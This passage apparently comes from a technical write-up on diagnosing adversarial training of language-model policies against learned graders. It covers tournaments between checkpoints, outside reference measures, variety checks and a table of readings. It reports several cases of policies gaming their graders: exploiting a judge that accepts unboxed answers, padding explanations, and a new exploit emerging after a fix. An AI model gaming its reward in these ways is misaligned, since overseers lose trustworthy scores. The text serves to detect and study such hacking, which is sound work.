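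Another way to search is to edit text directly, without training a policy. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) did this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* with reward models and with retrievers, which rank passages by their relevance to a query. They trained one retriever to resist such edits, and only 9% of attacks then got an irrelevant passage ranked first. When they tried up to 16 times as many edits, the figure rose to 78%.

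The edited text is often gibberish that a policy might never write. This kind of search can therefore prove that a flaw exists, but training a policy is a better test of whether a policy can find it.

A search that finds no flaws in the grader is more informative if the same method has been shown to find a known flaw. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted any answer not written in the usual box, and confirmed that a policy began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted responses. An engineer could similarly plant flaws of known rarity in copies of the grader, run the search on them, and report the rarest flaw it found.

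The search for exploits has to start again after every fix. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning exploit in two runs, a different one took hold only 10 steps later than the original had in one run, and 20 steps later in the other.

### Adding the two gains

In a zero-sum game, the new grader's gain plus the new policy's gain equals the duality gap, because the current payoff cancels out. It cancels only if both players compete over the same payoff. The market simulator nearly meets this condition. Its critic is trained to widen a gap in scores that the simulator is trained to narrow, but the two have separate penalties.

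Most graders that learn from right and wrong answers have a different objective from the policy's. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator turns correct reasoning steps into wrong ones and a reward model is trained to spot them. Their rewards are separate, but both depend on whether the altered step is actually wrong.

We can still add the two gains in such a game, and the sum is zero if and only if the game is at an equilibrium. But the size of the sum depends on arbitrary units. For example, multiplying the policy's rewards by 10 makes its possible gain ten times as large but leaves GRPO's updates unchanged. The proof that a small duality gap implies a small JSD also doesn't carry over to such a game. Reporting the two gains separately is clearer, with the new policy's change in score shown next to its change in correctness.

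### Tournaments between saved copies

Training new opponents takes a lot of computation, and reusing the ones that training has already produced takes less. Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, saved 20 copies of a GAN's generator and discriminator during training and tested every generator against every discriminator. A generator's win rate was the share of images, real and generated, that the discriminator misjudged.

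For adversarial imitation, each match between a saved policy and a saved grader could record how often the grader scores the policy's response above the teacher's response to the same prompt. This avoids comparing raw scores from different graders. In the two invented examples below, policies P1, P2 and P3 and graders G1, G2 and G3 come from the beginning, middle and end of a run.

Steady progress:

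| | G1 | G2 | G3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 32% |
| P2 | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| P3 | 85% | 70% | 50% | 68% |

A cycle:

| | G1 | G2 | G3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| P2 | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| P3 | 30% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

An ordinary training curve shows only the diagonal, which pairs each policy with the grader from the same point in training. The curve stays at 50% in both runs. Comparing neighbouring copies doesn't distinguish the runs either, because in both tables each policy scores 70% against the previous grader and 30% against the next one.

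The tables differ only in the entries that pair a checkpoint from the start of the run with one from the end. In the cycling run, G3 can no longer detect P1's faults, and P3 again has faults that G1 could detect.

With the win rate as the payoff, the saved copies also give a lower bound on the duality gap that takes little compute to calculate. Grnarova and colleagues tried a similar shortcut, choosing the strongest opponent from saved copies instead of training one. In the cycle, replacing G3 with G1 would lower P3's win rate from 50% to 30%, and replacing P3 with P1 would raise the win rate against G3 from 50% to 70%. The duality gap for the last pair is therefore at least 40 percentage points. In the run with steady progress, the bound is zero because no saved opponent does better than the current one. This doesn't show convergence, since a newly trained opponent might well do better.

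Olsson and colleagues also gave each generator a skill rating, calculated much like a chess player's. On photographs of house numbers, both the win rate and the rating tracked training progress about as well as a score based on a separate classifier. The rating still worked when the researchers left out matches between copies from distant points in training. In the invented examples, though, leaving out those matches would make the two tables identical, and ratings would rise even in the run that was cycling. Detecting cycling therefore requires at least some matches between distant copies.

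Tournaments can be useful where no good fixed measure exists. Olsson and colleagues trained a GAN on drawings of apples and measured the Fréchet distance of its output using a network trained on house numbers. The distance stopped improving after 1,300 steps, but the drawings continued to look better and the generator's tournament skill rating kept rising.

But a tournament can become unreliable when training succeeds. On a simple problem, the generator became almost perfect after about 8,000 steps, and discriminators from that point on could not usefully judge even older generators. Olsson and colleagues solved this by using discriminators that had trained against ten past opponents. Something similar could happen to a grader once the policy matches the teacher, so an apparent cycle late in training is worth rechecking with graders that were also trained on older outputs.

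The results are also relative to the saved graders, so a policy that beats them all by exploiting a flaw they share would seem to make steady progress.

### An outside measure

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* gives an example of why a policy needs a judge besides the one it trains against. In one of its creative-writing runs, a separate reference model's rating of the policy peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the recorded training, although the policy was still learning from the training judge's preferences. The reference model stayed fixed, like the network behind FID, and the policy did not train on its ratings.

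The obvious reference is an exact check, such as a known answer or unit tests that the policy can't change, if one exists. Otherwise, researchers often use a stronger model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) switched to a different reference model when it tested larger policies and graders, because the reference had to be more capable than the grader.

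*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training grader's marks with the unanimous judgement of three leading models from different families on each criterion of a marking scheme. Both sets of marks cover the same responses and follow the same scheme, so any difference comes from how the scheme is applied, and the comparison can't reveal a fault in the scheme itself.

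A learned reference may also share the grader's preferences. In the creative-writing study, the reference model came from the same model family as the training judges and had supplied their labels. It agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but it may have been less reliable on stories from a heavily trained policy. In seven of eight comparisons, it gave higher peak ratings to policies trained by judges that answered without reasoning first. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of these settings, it chose those policies' stories in only 42. People could check a sample of late outputs, where disagreement seems most likely.

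Even an exact measure can hide a problem if it combines several quantities into one number. Arunkumar and colleagues took the policy that had learned to pad its explanations and tested it on real access rules, where citing nearly everything happened to be a good strategy. The policy got the highest combined score of any version, 0.78, although its precision tied for the lowest. Logging precision and recall separately would have shown the padding.

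An outside measure stops being independent once the policy trains on it, as happened with FID. Repeatedly using the measure to choose between saved policies also weakens it, but more slowly. Suppose 25 saved policies are equally good and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring one will look about 2 points better than average by chance.

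The effect can be modest. In a pilot of the market simulator, the chosen copies had 19.4% less error than the pre-trained simulator on the data used to choose them, and 17.5% less on new data. Engineers can correct for it by keeping a set of prompts that nobody uses until the choice is final. If they change the settings after seeing the result, they need another new set.

### Is the policy still varied?

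A policy can get high quality ratings while producing very little variety. In one creative-writing run, 94% of the policy's stories had the same opening line at the point when the reference model rated the policy highest. Tournaments that judge one response at a time can also miss this lack of variety. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest judging whole batches instead.

Loss of variety in the policy's mistakes can also make a grader look better than it is. A mathematics grader might catch 95% of arithmetic slips but only 40% of unjustified steps. If the policy makes both mistakes equally often, the grader catches about 68% of wrong answers. If the policy's mistakes shift until 95% of them are arithmetic slips, the same grader catches 92%.

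Lyu and colleagues saw a hidden flaw of this kind. In one run, the policy settled on an exploit that the judge accepted on 61% of problems, though the judge accepted another worthless answer on 90%. That answer never spread because the policy had stopped producing it, so checking the judge only on the policy's current outputs would have missed the worse flaw.

The engineer can keep an archive of labelled responses from throughout training and test each new grader on all of them, giving every type of mistake equal weight. If the grader's accuracy is high on current responses but falling on the archive, it is forgetting how to grade earlier responses.

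For the policy, the simplest check is to sample many responses to the same prompts at every checkpoint and count the different correct solutions. Two responses can use the same method in different words, so a person or a separate model has to group them by method. When there are too many solutions to count, the birthday test could estimate the number.

When only the final answers have labels, the engineer can compare the policy's accuracy on one attempt with the share of problems it solves at least once in several attempts. A policy that always solves the same half of the problems and a policy that solves each problem half the time both score 50% on one attempt. With eight attempts per problem, the first still solves 50% of the problems, while the second solves 99.6% at least once.

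It is also useful to count specific habits. The padding in the explanations was clear from the number of features they cited, but not from their word count.

### What each reading could mean

A flat curve can also mean that the policy no longer gets a useful training signal. One of Arunkumar and colleagues' graders checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. The score it gave reached the maximum almost immediately, and in 137 of 150 steps every response in a group got the same score, so the policy had nothing to learn from in those steps. The true score ended at 0.71, slightly below where it began. The table lists this and other interpretations, with a measurement that could help distinguish the possible causes.

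| Reading | Possible states | Measurement to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward rising | The policy is improving, it is exploiting the grader, or the grader's scores have drifted upwards | Score one stored set of responses with every saved grader to detect drift, and apply the outside measure to new responses |
| Average reward flat at its maximum | The policy has mastered the task, it has found an exploit, or the grader can't detect the remaining faults | Outside measure, and a new grader trained on fresh labels |
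| Average reward flat below its maximum | Both are improving, the policy has stalled, or the two are going in circles | Tournament that includes distant copies, with the outside measure |
| Grader loss flat | Equilibrium, equal progress, a cycle, or a rule that pauses the grader's updates | Log of the pauses, tournament, then newly trained opponents |
| Grader loss falling, with labels for right and wrong | The grader has improved, the policy gets more answers right, or it makes fewer kinds of mistake | Ranking of right over wrong answers in a labelled archive |
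| Imitation grader's accuracy at chance | The policy matches the teacher, or the grader is weak or out of date | New grader trained against the frozen policy, and a check of variety |
| Imitation grader's accuracy far above chance | The policy is poor, or it is good but has a recognisable habit | Outside measure |
| New policy finds no exploit in the frozen grader | The grader is robust, or the search was too short or used problems that were too easy | Same search against a copy with a planted flaw, then a longer search on hard problems |
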